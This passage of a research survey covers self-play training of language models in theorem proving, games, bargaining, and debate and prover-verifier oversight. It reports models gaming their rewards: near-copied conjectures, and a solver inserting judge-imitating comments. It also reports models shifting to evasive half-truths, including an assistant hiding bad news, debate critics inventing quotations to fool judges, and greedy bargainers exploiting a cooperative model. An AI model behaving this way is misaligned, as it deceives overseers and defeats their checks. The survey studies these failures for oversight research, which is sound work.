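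*Designing Game of Theorems* foresaw this problem in 2019. It imagined provers competing on 100 known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture, the unsolved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It predicted that improvement would stop once a prover could prove all 100, because Goldbach's conjecture was so much harder that small improvements would not change the results. The remedy would be new conjectures that helped with the target and were not too hard for the current prover. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* took the view that self-play mainly provides a series of tasks of increasing difficulty, so people could supply the series themselves and leave the rest to expert iteration.

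*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) uses a model, the proposer, to write the conjectures that a solver tries to prove. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related statement. Given $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$, for instance, it might write $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 \ge ab + bc + ca$, which follows from applying the first inequality to each pair of variables, adding the results and halving. The solver trains on its correct proofs, as in expert iteration. The proposer trains on conjectures that the solver proves only rarely, after they are filtered for elegance. As the solver improves, only harder conjectures meet the first condition.

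After generating 51.3 billion tokens in training, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection. The previous best, from expert iteration, was 13.1%, but that result came from earlier work, so the comparison mixes the effect of self-play with differences in models and computing budgets. Dong and Ma also track cumulative solve rates, in which a statement counts as solved once any attempt has succeeded. These rates can rise with more attempts even if the model learns nothing.

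STP's benchmark scores also depend on many attempts. With 3,200 tries per problem, it solved 65.0% of miniF2F, 23.9% of ProofNet and 8 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench. With that many tries, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each try will succeed about 96% of the time. Bailey and colleagues give a more modest estimate of what self-play adds. They carefully tuned ordinary reinforcement learning before comparing it with their own later self-play system, and the limit they fitted for self-play was only 7% higher.

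Lean guarantees that STP's proofs are correct, but the choice of conjectures has the same weakness as the choice of bugs. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and that training can be unstable. *CompassPlay* reports a more extreme case from using its gradient reward in Lean. This time the reference was the proof of the same theorem that the proposer had just read, so the easiest way to earn the reward was to copy the theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the usable conjectures were near-copies, many differing only in variable names. All of them were provable, so Lean's checks did not exclude them. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

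There is also little theory on when such a system should keep improving. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that most analysis concerns opponents in zero-sum games, whereas a theorem proposer and solver have different roles and largely cooperate. The guarantees for self-play in games like chess therefore don't apply here.

STP is close to Schaul's hypothetical mathematics system. Its results support the 2019 argument for new conjectures and show the improvement everyone expected in a field where answers can be checked. Nobody had predicted the size of the gain.

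### AlphaProof and the problem with its own curriculum

The most famous result in this area comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025. It combines a language model with a search over proof steps, much as AlphaZero searched over moves, and it learned by attempting millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it adds a second stage in which a language model writes many variants of a single problem that AlphaProof has failed to solve. AlphaProof trains on the variants it can prove, then tries the original again.

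At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver medallist's score. However, it needed days of computation, far longer than the contestants had.

AlphaProof is only partly self-play. The prover learns from its own attempts, but it has no opponent, and the model that writes the problem variants stays fixed regardless of how useful they are. In the table above, this is closest to training only the solver, with a proposer that has a very specific target. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty added little in the coding experiments, so keeping that model fixed may do little harm, especially when all its variants concern a single problem. The Olympiad result does not show how much the variants added, because the same days of computation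 could have gone into a longer search for a proof of the original problem.

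## What do models learn from playing games and bargaining with each other?

AlphaProof has no opponent, but in a board or card game a copy of the model can be the opponent, and the rules decide who won, as they did for AlphaZero. Winning at tic-tac-toe is of little use in itself, so researchers have mostly studied whether training on games makes a language model better at other tasks.

### Poker practice and mathematics tests

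*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a small trading game called Simple Negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each poker player puts in one chip, gets one card, and may bet one more chip. A player with the jack always loses if the cards are shown, so when facing a bet, that player loses two chips by calling and one by folding.

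One model plays both sides. Its instructions specify its role, and on each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. It learns only from the final result, scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Many games favour one side, such as the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average *b* of the results for each role *p* in each game *G*, and measures every new result *R* against it:

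$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Suppose the first player averages +0.3 and the second −0.3. A win then has an advantage of 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, for whom winning is harder. Without subtracting these averages, training would tend to reinforce whatever the first player wrote and discourage whatever the second wrote, even when both played as well as usual. These effects cancel out over very many games, but SPIRAL learns from only 128 samples per step, so they would add a lot of noise to each update.

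When Liu and colleagues left the correction out, the model stopped reasoning. Its text per move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the correction, the average rose from 40% to 47%.

They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, although the training had included no such problems. For comparison, they trained other models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

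| Starting model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play on three games | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

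Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about one point. Surprisingly, this three-card game improved mathematics, but the gains were large only for models that had not yet been fine-tuned. The two fine-tuned models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. As with the models that set their own problems, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer and present it properly.

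The game results support this suspicion. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a player moving at random won 24.5%, so the untrained model was probably making illegal moves. In a dice game called Pig, which was not part of the training, the untrained model won 0.2% of games, and training on any one of the three games raised that to more than 97%. Across six games, the model trained on all three averaged 59.5%, barely ahead of an ordinary instruction-tuned model without this training (57.6%).

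Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that games teach habits of reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, their model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Mathematics scores rose from 31.2 to 39.6 over the same period. But working through cases is a natural way to solve many mathematics problems, so finding it in both places doesn't show that the model learned it from poker.

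### Taboo, Hanabi and a second look at SPIRAL

A year earlier, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, tried a game played entirely in conversation. Their method, SPAG, uses Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word, such as "conversation", and tries to get the defender to say it first. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it before saying it by accident. A program can decide the winner by looking for the word.

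The models first imitated games played by GPT-4, then went through three rounds of self-play using words from a list of about 50,000. LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight general benchmarks rose from 49.17 to 50.22 after imitation, then to 51.69, 52.19 and 52.58 over the three rounds of self-play. Baichuan-2-13B's average rose from 54.21 to 55.45 after imitation, then to 56.09, 56.52 and 56.75.

Each round of self-play added less than the one before, for both models. These three data points suggest a plateau more readily than rapid improvement, though Cheng and colleagues wrote that the results bring language models closer to an "AlphaGo Zero moment", in which self-play quickly takes them beyond human performance. SPAG also mixed ordinary instruction data into its self-play training. Adding only that data after imitation gave the two models scores of 51.20 and 55.80, which leaves gains of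 1.4 points and one point, respectively, from self-play itself.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added cooperation. It trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Each correctly played card earns both players a point. MARSHAL also compares each role's results only with other results from the same role, and it credits each turn with the rewards that come after it.

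The trained model improved at harder games it had not practised, by up to 28.7% in the poker game Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% in a larger version of Hanabi. Its average on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks rose from 60.74 to 62.79 when it worked alone. The gains were larger when Yuan and colleagues put copies of it into two existing multi-agent systems. The average rose from 72.45 to 75.96 in a system where the copies argue, and from 79.14 to 82.15 in one where they cooperate. The researchers also found fewer cases of an agent ignoring what another had written, plausibly because the model had practised with a partner. The most striking result, a 10-point gain on AIME 2024, amounts to three more problems out of 30.

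Yuan and colleagues also tested a SPIRAL model, which scored 63.75 when working alone, slightly better than their own model. This gain is less impressive when broken down by benchmark. Nearly all of it came from AQUA, an algebra set where the score rose from 39.8% to 51.2%, and AMC 2023, where a 10-point gain is four problems out of 40. The untrained model scored 80.7% on AQUA when copies of it argued with each other, so its 39.8% when working alone probably reflects how it presented its answers more than how well it does algebra.

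As set out earlier, if training only on a competitive game makes a model better at mathematics, that counts against Sutskever's view that the skills learned from such games stay narrow. SPIRAL found this improvement in untuned models trained on poker. Two research groups found gains of only one to three points in models that were already competent, so his view was closer to correct for the models people use.

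### Does the opponent have to keep improving?

AlphaZero trained against a copy of itself, so its opponent was always equally strong. Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters for language models by replacing the copy with a fixed opponent. Training against a player that chose random moves led to collapse, which is a useful control because some models improve even with random rewards. Training against the fixed models Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite worked at first but then levelled off, with smaller benchmark gains than self-play.

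They also report that one model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning about 51% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They think the first model was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses and the second was still learning. The win rates aren't enough to tell, because a model that was truly improving would also win more often against Gemini, and two versions of a model that had stopped improving would also split their games evenly. The benchmark scores are better evidence.

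Yuan and colleagues found a clearer difference between training against a fixed expert and self-play. Their tic-tac-toe model scored higher at tic-tac-toe when trained against the expert (88.0 versus 75.3 when moving first). But it did worse than the self-play model at Connect Four (20.4 versus 30.7 when moving first) and at both versions of Hanabi (34.9 versus 50.5 on the small one). At the two poker games, it did worse when moving first and better when moving second. The model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero on every other game.

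### Games of hidden roles

In social deduction games, a small hidden team knows who is on which side, but most players don't. Players have to persuade, accuse and bluff, and the rules determine which team won. These games therefore provide a verifiable reward for social skills, which a person or another model would otherwise have to judge.

A game's final result is a very weak signal of which messages helped in a long discussion. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) therefore scores each message. Its game is based on *Among Us*, in which crewmates try to finish their tasks and find an impostor who is killing them. After each message, the system asks every crewmate whom it would vote for. Crewmates learn to listen by predicting the impostor, and learn to speak by earning a reward when their messages shift the other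 crewmates' beliefs towards the truth. If the others gave the impostor a 30% chance before a message and 50% after it, the speaker earns a reward even if the crew later loses.

With these rewards, crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and over three times as often as an untrained model more than four times their size. They also began to accuse suspects and offer evidence without training on examples of human play. Sarkar and colleagues needed a game in which the impostor's identity is recorded, so their method would be hard to use in a real argument where nobody knows the answer.

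In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games using only the final result. One was Werewolves, where two werewolves secretly kill villagers at night and everyone votes to execute a suspect by day. Qwen3-4B won 33.3% of these games against Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model, before training and 81.1% after. Its win rate on three other hidden-role games that it had not practised rose from 38.6% to 54.4%.

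Only one player was learning in these experiments. Frozen copies of an earlier version of the model filled its team's other seats, and Gemma, also frozen, played the other team. The results therefore did not come from self-play, or from multi-agent training in the sense used here. About half of the gain on the practised games came before any reinforcement learning, when the model imitated winning turns by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma, which raised its score to 56.7%. Imitation hardly helped on the other games, leaving the score at 39.7%, so nearly all of the gain there came from reinforcement learning.

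He and colleagues tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams. After 40 training steps, it won 68.6% of the games it had trained on against Gemma, an opponent it had not trained against, while a model trained against Gemma won 68.1%. But near step 90 the self-play model collapsed, producing text until it hit the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. All 12 runs with a single learner finished without collapsing.

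This contradicts SPIRAL and MARSHAL, where self-play was the more robust choice. A missing role correction can't explain the difference, because He and colleagues also computed each team's advantages separately. Their games have four to six players and long discussions, so more can go wrong than in tic-tac-toe. Their fixed-opponent training also covered three games at once, whereas the MARSHAL runs that failed to generalise each covered only one.

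The gain on unfamiliar games is less certain than the gain on practised games. The 54.4% comes from the best checkpoint of the main run, after 180 steps. By step 240, the same run had improved to 85.6% on the practised games but fallen to 44.7% on the unfamiliar ones. A repeat of the run reached 51.4% on the unfamiliar games after 60 steps, then fell to 38.1% by step 180, lower than before reinforcement learning. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8%. These declines could not have been predicted from the win rate on the practised games, which kept rising.

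Some of what the model learned apparently worked only against Gemma, the opponent it had trained against. When it played for the majority, who must find the hidden players, its win rate over all six games rose by about 16 points against both Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, a model it had not faced in training. In Werewolves, the villagers learned to share what they knew and vote together. They all voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and won 36 of those 37. When the model played on the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen.

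The kind of deception also changed. Hidden players told fewer outright lies but more often accused players they knew to be innocent (34% of speeches, up from 22%), which is harder to disprove from the game's record. The same shift appeared outside the games, in a test where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations to 31% over the full run, while evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%.

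Training did not make the model sound more like a person, either. It began copying other players' speeches almost word for word, and its believability score fell. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports a similar result. In blinded ratings of 74 matched pairs of games, the trained model was rated higher for social influence and coordination in 45 pairs and the untrained one in 7. Excluding the most highly rated games, social influence improved by 1.31 points but human-like play by only 0.27.

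These social skills are narrow. Across 17 competitive games, He and colleagues found that models improved in hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining. Changes in bluffing, social strategy and simple matrix games were not significant. These results fit fairly well with Sutskever's view that competitive play is good for negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategising.

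### A bargaining game with adjustable payoffs

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game whose payoffs they could adjust from full cooperation to strict competition. Two players divide some books, hats and balls, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. They discuss the split, and each privately submits a list of what it will take. If the two lists don't add up to exactly the items available, both players get zero.

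If the first player's items are worth *X* to it and the second player's are worth *Y* to the second player, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

and the second player's is $Y + \lambda X$. With λ = 0, each player cares only about its own items. With λ = 1 they share one total, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

Suppose there are one book, two hats and three balls. Ana values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1. Ben values the book at 4, each hat at 0 and each ball at 2. The whole collection is worth 10 to each of them.

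| Result | Own items only (λ = 0) | Cooperative (λ = 1) | Strictly competitive (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes the hats, Ben the rest | Ana 6, Ben 10 | 16 each | Ana −4, Ben +4 |
| Ana takes the hats and balls, Ben the book | Ana 9, Ben 4 | 13 each | Ana +5, Ben −5 |
| No deal | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

When they care only about their own items, both deals beat no deal, but Ana prefers one and Ben the other. When they cooperate, they should find the deal with the highest total. Under strict competition, whoever would come out behind should refuse and take zero, so no deal is acceptable to both unless it splits the value evenly.

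Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself in each round, kept the conversations that scored above average, and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this up to ten times. When the model played with a copy of itself, its average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 with λ = 0 (about 14 times as high) and from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative game (17 times as high). With human partners, it rose from 0.8 to 4.9 with λ = 0 (six times as high) and from 4.6 to 11.6 in the cooperative game (2.5 times as high).

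These ratios are so large because the starting scores were close to zero. Untrained GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games. It invented items, contradicted itself and submitted lists that didn't match. Its average score was 0.4 across all games, or roughly 6 points per completed deal (0.4 / 0.068). After training, it completed 96.4% of its games but still earned about 6 points per deal, so it had learned to finish the game but improved little at bargaining. If it had started from GPT-4's untrained score of 4.3, the same final score would have been a gain of 35%.

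Cooperative deals improved from roughly 10 points to 13. But after excluding games without a deal, Liao and colleagues found that later versions did no better than earlier ones in the λ = 0 games with people. Only 49% of those games ended in a result that neither player could improve without hurting the other. Training GPT-3.5 on 300 human games raised its score against itself from 0.4 to 5.3. Two rounds of self-play then raised it to 6.2, and a third brought no further gain.

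The trained model also reached agreement less often with people than with a copy of itself. The rates were 76.5% with people and 96.4% with the copy in λ = 0 games, and 64.0% and 91.0% in cooperative games. Part of the gap arose because some people didn't read the model's long messages to the end. Self-play between two copies that both write long messages would never expose this problem.

Under strict competition, the model reached more deals with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. There was little for it to learn, because a player in this game can always guarantee itself a score of zero by refusing every deal. The result is therefore weak evidence against self-play, which theory supports in this kind of game.

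### When training makes models greedy

Liao and colleagues rewarded completed deals, which both players want. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied social dilemmas, where each player gains by being selfish but both lose if both are selfish. In one of their three games, players again divide hats, books and balls, but the values are public and the players don't need to agree. If they ask for more of an item than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests.

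Leaving out the books, suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 points each to Ana and 1 each to Ben, and ten balls, worth 1 each to Ana and 10 each to Ben. If each asks only for the items they value most, both get 100 points. If Ana asks for everything while Ben asks only for the balls, she gets all the hats and half the balls, for 105 points, and Ben gets 50. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Ana's score counts her gain of 5 but not Ben's loss of 50. If both ask for everything, they get 55 each.

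Piche and colleagues trained several open models in this way, with each agent learning from its own reward. In all three games, the models ended up with the payoffs of greedy play. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers removed its name and the usual names of the moves so that the models could not recall the standard advice. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much more capable model that cooperated too readily when set to think only briefly.

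This result passes the kind test. Experiments with small neural networks had produced the same greedy behavior as early as 1996. The training removed the cooperative habits that language models had learned from human text and later fine-tuning, which might otherwise have prevented this behavior.

The remedy that Piche and colleagues chose, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to each agent's usual advantage. For the first agent in round *t*, the total is

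$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

Here $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two agents' advantages, β sets the strength of the new term, and γ makes older rounds count for less. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the first agent and +2 for the second. If the first agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the total is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and training reinforces the move. If they add up to −2, the total is −1 − 2 × 2 = −5, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to be generous when it has been doing well and to stop when it hasn't. The agents also practise against stored earlier versions of themselves, so that they don't adapt only to the latest one.

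In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play every participant in conversations where the participants' goals conflict, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a car. The model became more willing to compromise rather than greedier, but cooperation was part of the reward. GPT-5 scored each participant on its relationship with the other and on following social rules, as well as on reaching its goal. Jiang and colleagues also had trouble with reward hacking.

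Two other 2026 studies trained a bargaining agent on its economic results. Liu (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller facing several buyers. It learned to open with a high price, find the buyers willing to pay most and close deals with them, and it made substantially more than leading commercial models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter agent more than doubled the reward of much larger models, after going through four phases of behaviour that ended in sophisticated persuasion. Both agents also did well against opponents they had not met in training. These results show that a model can learn to take a larger share, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if both sides of a market were trained this way.

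Zero-sum training was less stable than game theory suggested, and bargaining was more stable. Zero-sum training collapsed in SPIRAL without the role correction, and in He and colleagues' hidden-role games even with separate team advantages. The bargaining runs were fairly steady, and the social dilemmas reliably led to the same bad result. The theory describes where players end up if they keep learning well, but these collapses happened because the models stopped producing sensible text. The theoretical concern about bargaining was better founded, since the greedy players settled into a stable pattern that left both worse off.

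The harder test is whether bargainers trained separately can reach good deals. Piche and colleagues came closest to running this test when they froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and trained an ordinary learner against it. The learner did not find a way to exploit the agent and moved towards cooperation instead.

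## Does training models to debate make their answers easier to judge?

Unlike poker, where the rules determine who won, a debate depends on a judge, who may know less than the debaters and may pick the wrong side. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that such a judge could still reach the right answer if two equally capable models argued against each other.

In the debate game, two copies of a model each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob has answered the objection, rather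 than compare every destination in the world.

The argument assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues wrote that only experiments could show where this is true. If it is, they hoped both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium and self-play would get close to that equilibrium. They also hoped the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained without safety measures.

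### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

Suppose a judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, but hers must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After ten splits only one number is left, and the judge can check it. If all of Alice's counts had been right, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick.

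Doubling the range adds only one more split, which is why a short debate can settle a very large question. In general, if *H* is the judge's verdict on a question *q* and the statements $x_0, x_1, \dots$, Alice can win when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

This means Alice can choose an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob says, round after round, until the judge agrees with her. A judge who only checks a single answer can handle problems in the class NP, whose proposed solutions are quick to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

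Bob has to know which half is wrong, and he may need to count the primes himself to find out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original argument assumed an honest debater who could simulate an exponential number of steps. It gives new rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

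In the 2018 paper's only experiment, two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment involved no language, and the agents could reveal only genuine pixels, whereas debaters using language can make false statements.

### Debates between models that were not trained to debate

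Most later experiments had existing models debate without training them on the result. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, describe the record as mixed. Debate did not help the judge in several early experiments with human debaters, but it did in a later one with longer and more interactive debates.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a consultant, a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive, although Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous for models as strong as GPT-4.

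Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, and questions about images. Debate beat a consultant randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on every task. That is a fairly weak baseline, since the consultant is wrong half the time and the judge would sometimes do better to ignore it.

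More recent results suggest that whether debate helps depends on the abilities of both the critic and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and tasks, and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), add that the judge must also be above a certain level of ability.

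*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also gives some support to the assumption about lying. It found that models argued most persuasively for positions they otherwise took to be true. But training could change this, because it rewards debaters for winning whichever side they are on.

### Training debaters on the judge's verdict

Arnesen and colleagues tested this directly. They used the same kind of reading questions, with one debater defending the right answer and the other defending the most tempting wrong one. Each debater made an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in reply. The judge saw the speeches, including any quotations from the story, but not the story itself.

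The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first trained to imitate debates by people and GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts to give a realistic probability for each answer. The fine-tuning mattered because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

To create training data, one debater wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns. That gives two opening speeches, four second speeches and four possible endings. Each speech earned the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer over all the endings that followed it. The model then learned to prefer the better speech of each pair, with the target probability

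$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,(r(y_0) - r(y_1))}}$$

Here $r$ is a speech's reward, and $\gamma$ was 7 for the debaters. If one speech leads to an average confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.5, the target is about 0.80. A pair with nearly equal rewards therefore has little effect on the model. Arnesen and colleagues did this for both sides of 1,252 questions in each of two rounds. They did not reward the debaters for helping the judge find the right answer.

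After training, the model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than when judging the starting version's debates. On 433 test questions, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier attempt to train debaters, in 2023, found no significant improvement.

A consultant trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted its answer 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself. The debater's gains carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o, but the consultant's carried over much less well, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

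Arnesen and colleagues then varied what the judge saw to find out why debate helped.

| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Two consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides, even when neither has seen the other's arguments, accounts for seven of the nine points between a single consultant and a debate. One-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, also worked as well as two-turn ones. Exposing the other side's lies, the expected reason debate works, contributed little here. The benefit came mainly from having evidence for both answers, and perhaps from training against an opponent, which made empty claims less likely to succeed.

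### Making solutions easier to check

A correct answer can also be hard to judge because the model explains it badly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

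To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained one model in two roles, a helpful prover that should write correct solutions and a sneaky prover that should write wrong ones. Both tried to convince a verifier, a separate model with typically about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. In each round, a new verifier trained on solutions from the starting model and earlier provers, and then the provers trained against it. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its batch, the prover earned

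$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover therefore gains 0.5 for a correct solution that scores 0.5 above average, while the sneaky prover loses 0.5 for the same solution. Either prover loses 1 for an unconvincing solution.

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a model could avoid some of the loss by solving the problem in its own way first and then writing a separate explanation.

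The same training also made the sneaky prover's mistakes subtler, and people caught fewer of them, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifiers became harder to fool, but only at some sizes. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also needs known answers during training, so it can't yet help with questions that nobody knows how to grade.

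*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) extends the idea to mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. A proof writer and a verifier improve in turn, and the writer earns reward for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before submitting them. A further check, called meta-verification, tests whether the faults the verifier reports are real. As the proofs get harder, the system spends more computation on checking them and uses the results as new training labels, without human marking. DeepSeek-AI reports strong results in competition mathematics, but this doesn't show that people find the proofs easier to check. Unlike the sneaky prover, neither model is trained to deceive the other, but both could still make the same mistakes.

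### When the critic learns to fool the judge

Google DeepMind ran the largest test of debate training so far. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One model played both a solver and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The training never used the correct answers.

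Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
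| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The 2.1-point gain is small, but the stability matters more in practice. On a task without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training a solver before it gets worse.

This success depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a word limit, the arguments kept growing, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

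In one prompt, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge.

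The solver can improve even when the critic misleads the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another group in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic won with spurious objections. This is probably because the solver learns from differences between the scores of its own answers. A critic that attacks everything lowers all the scores, but correct answers can still score higher than wrong ones. If so, debate could be useful for training a solver even when the debate itself is unreliable.

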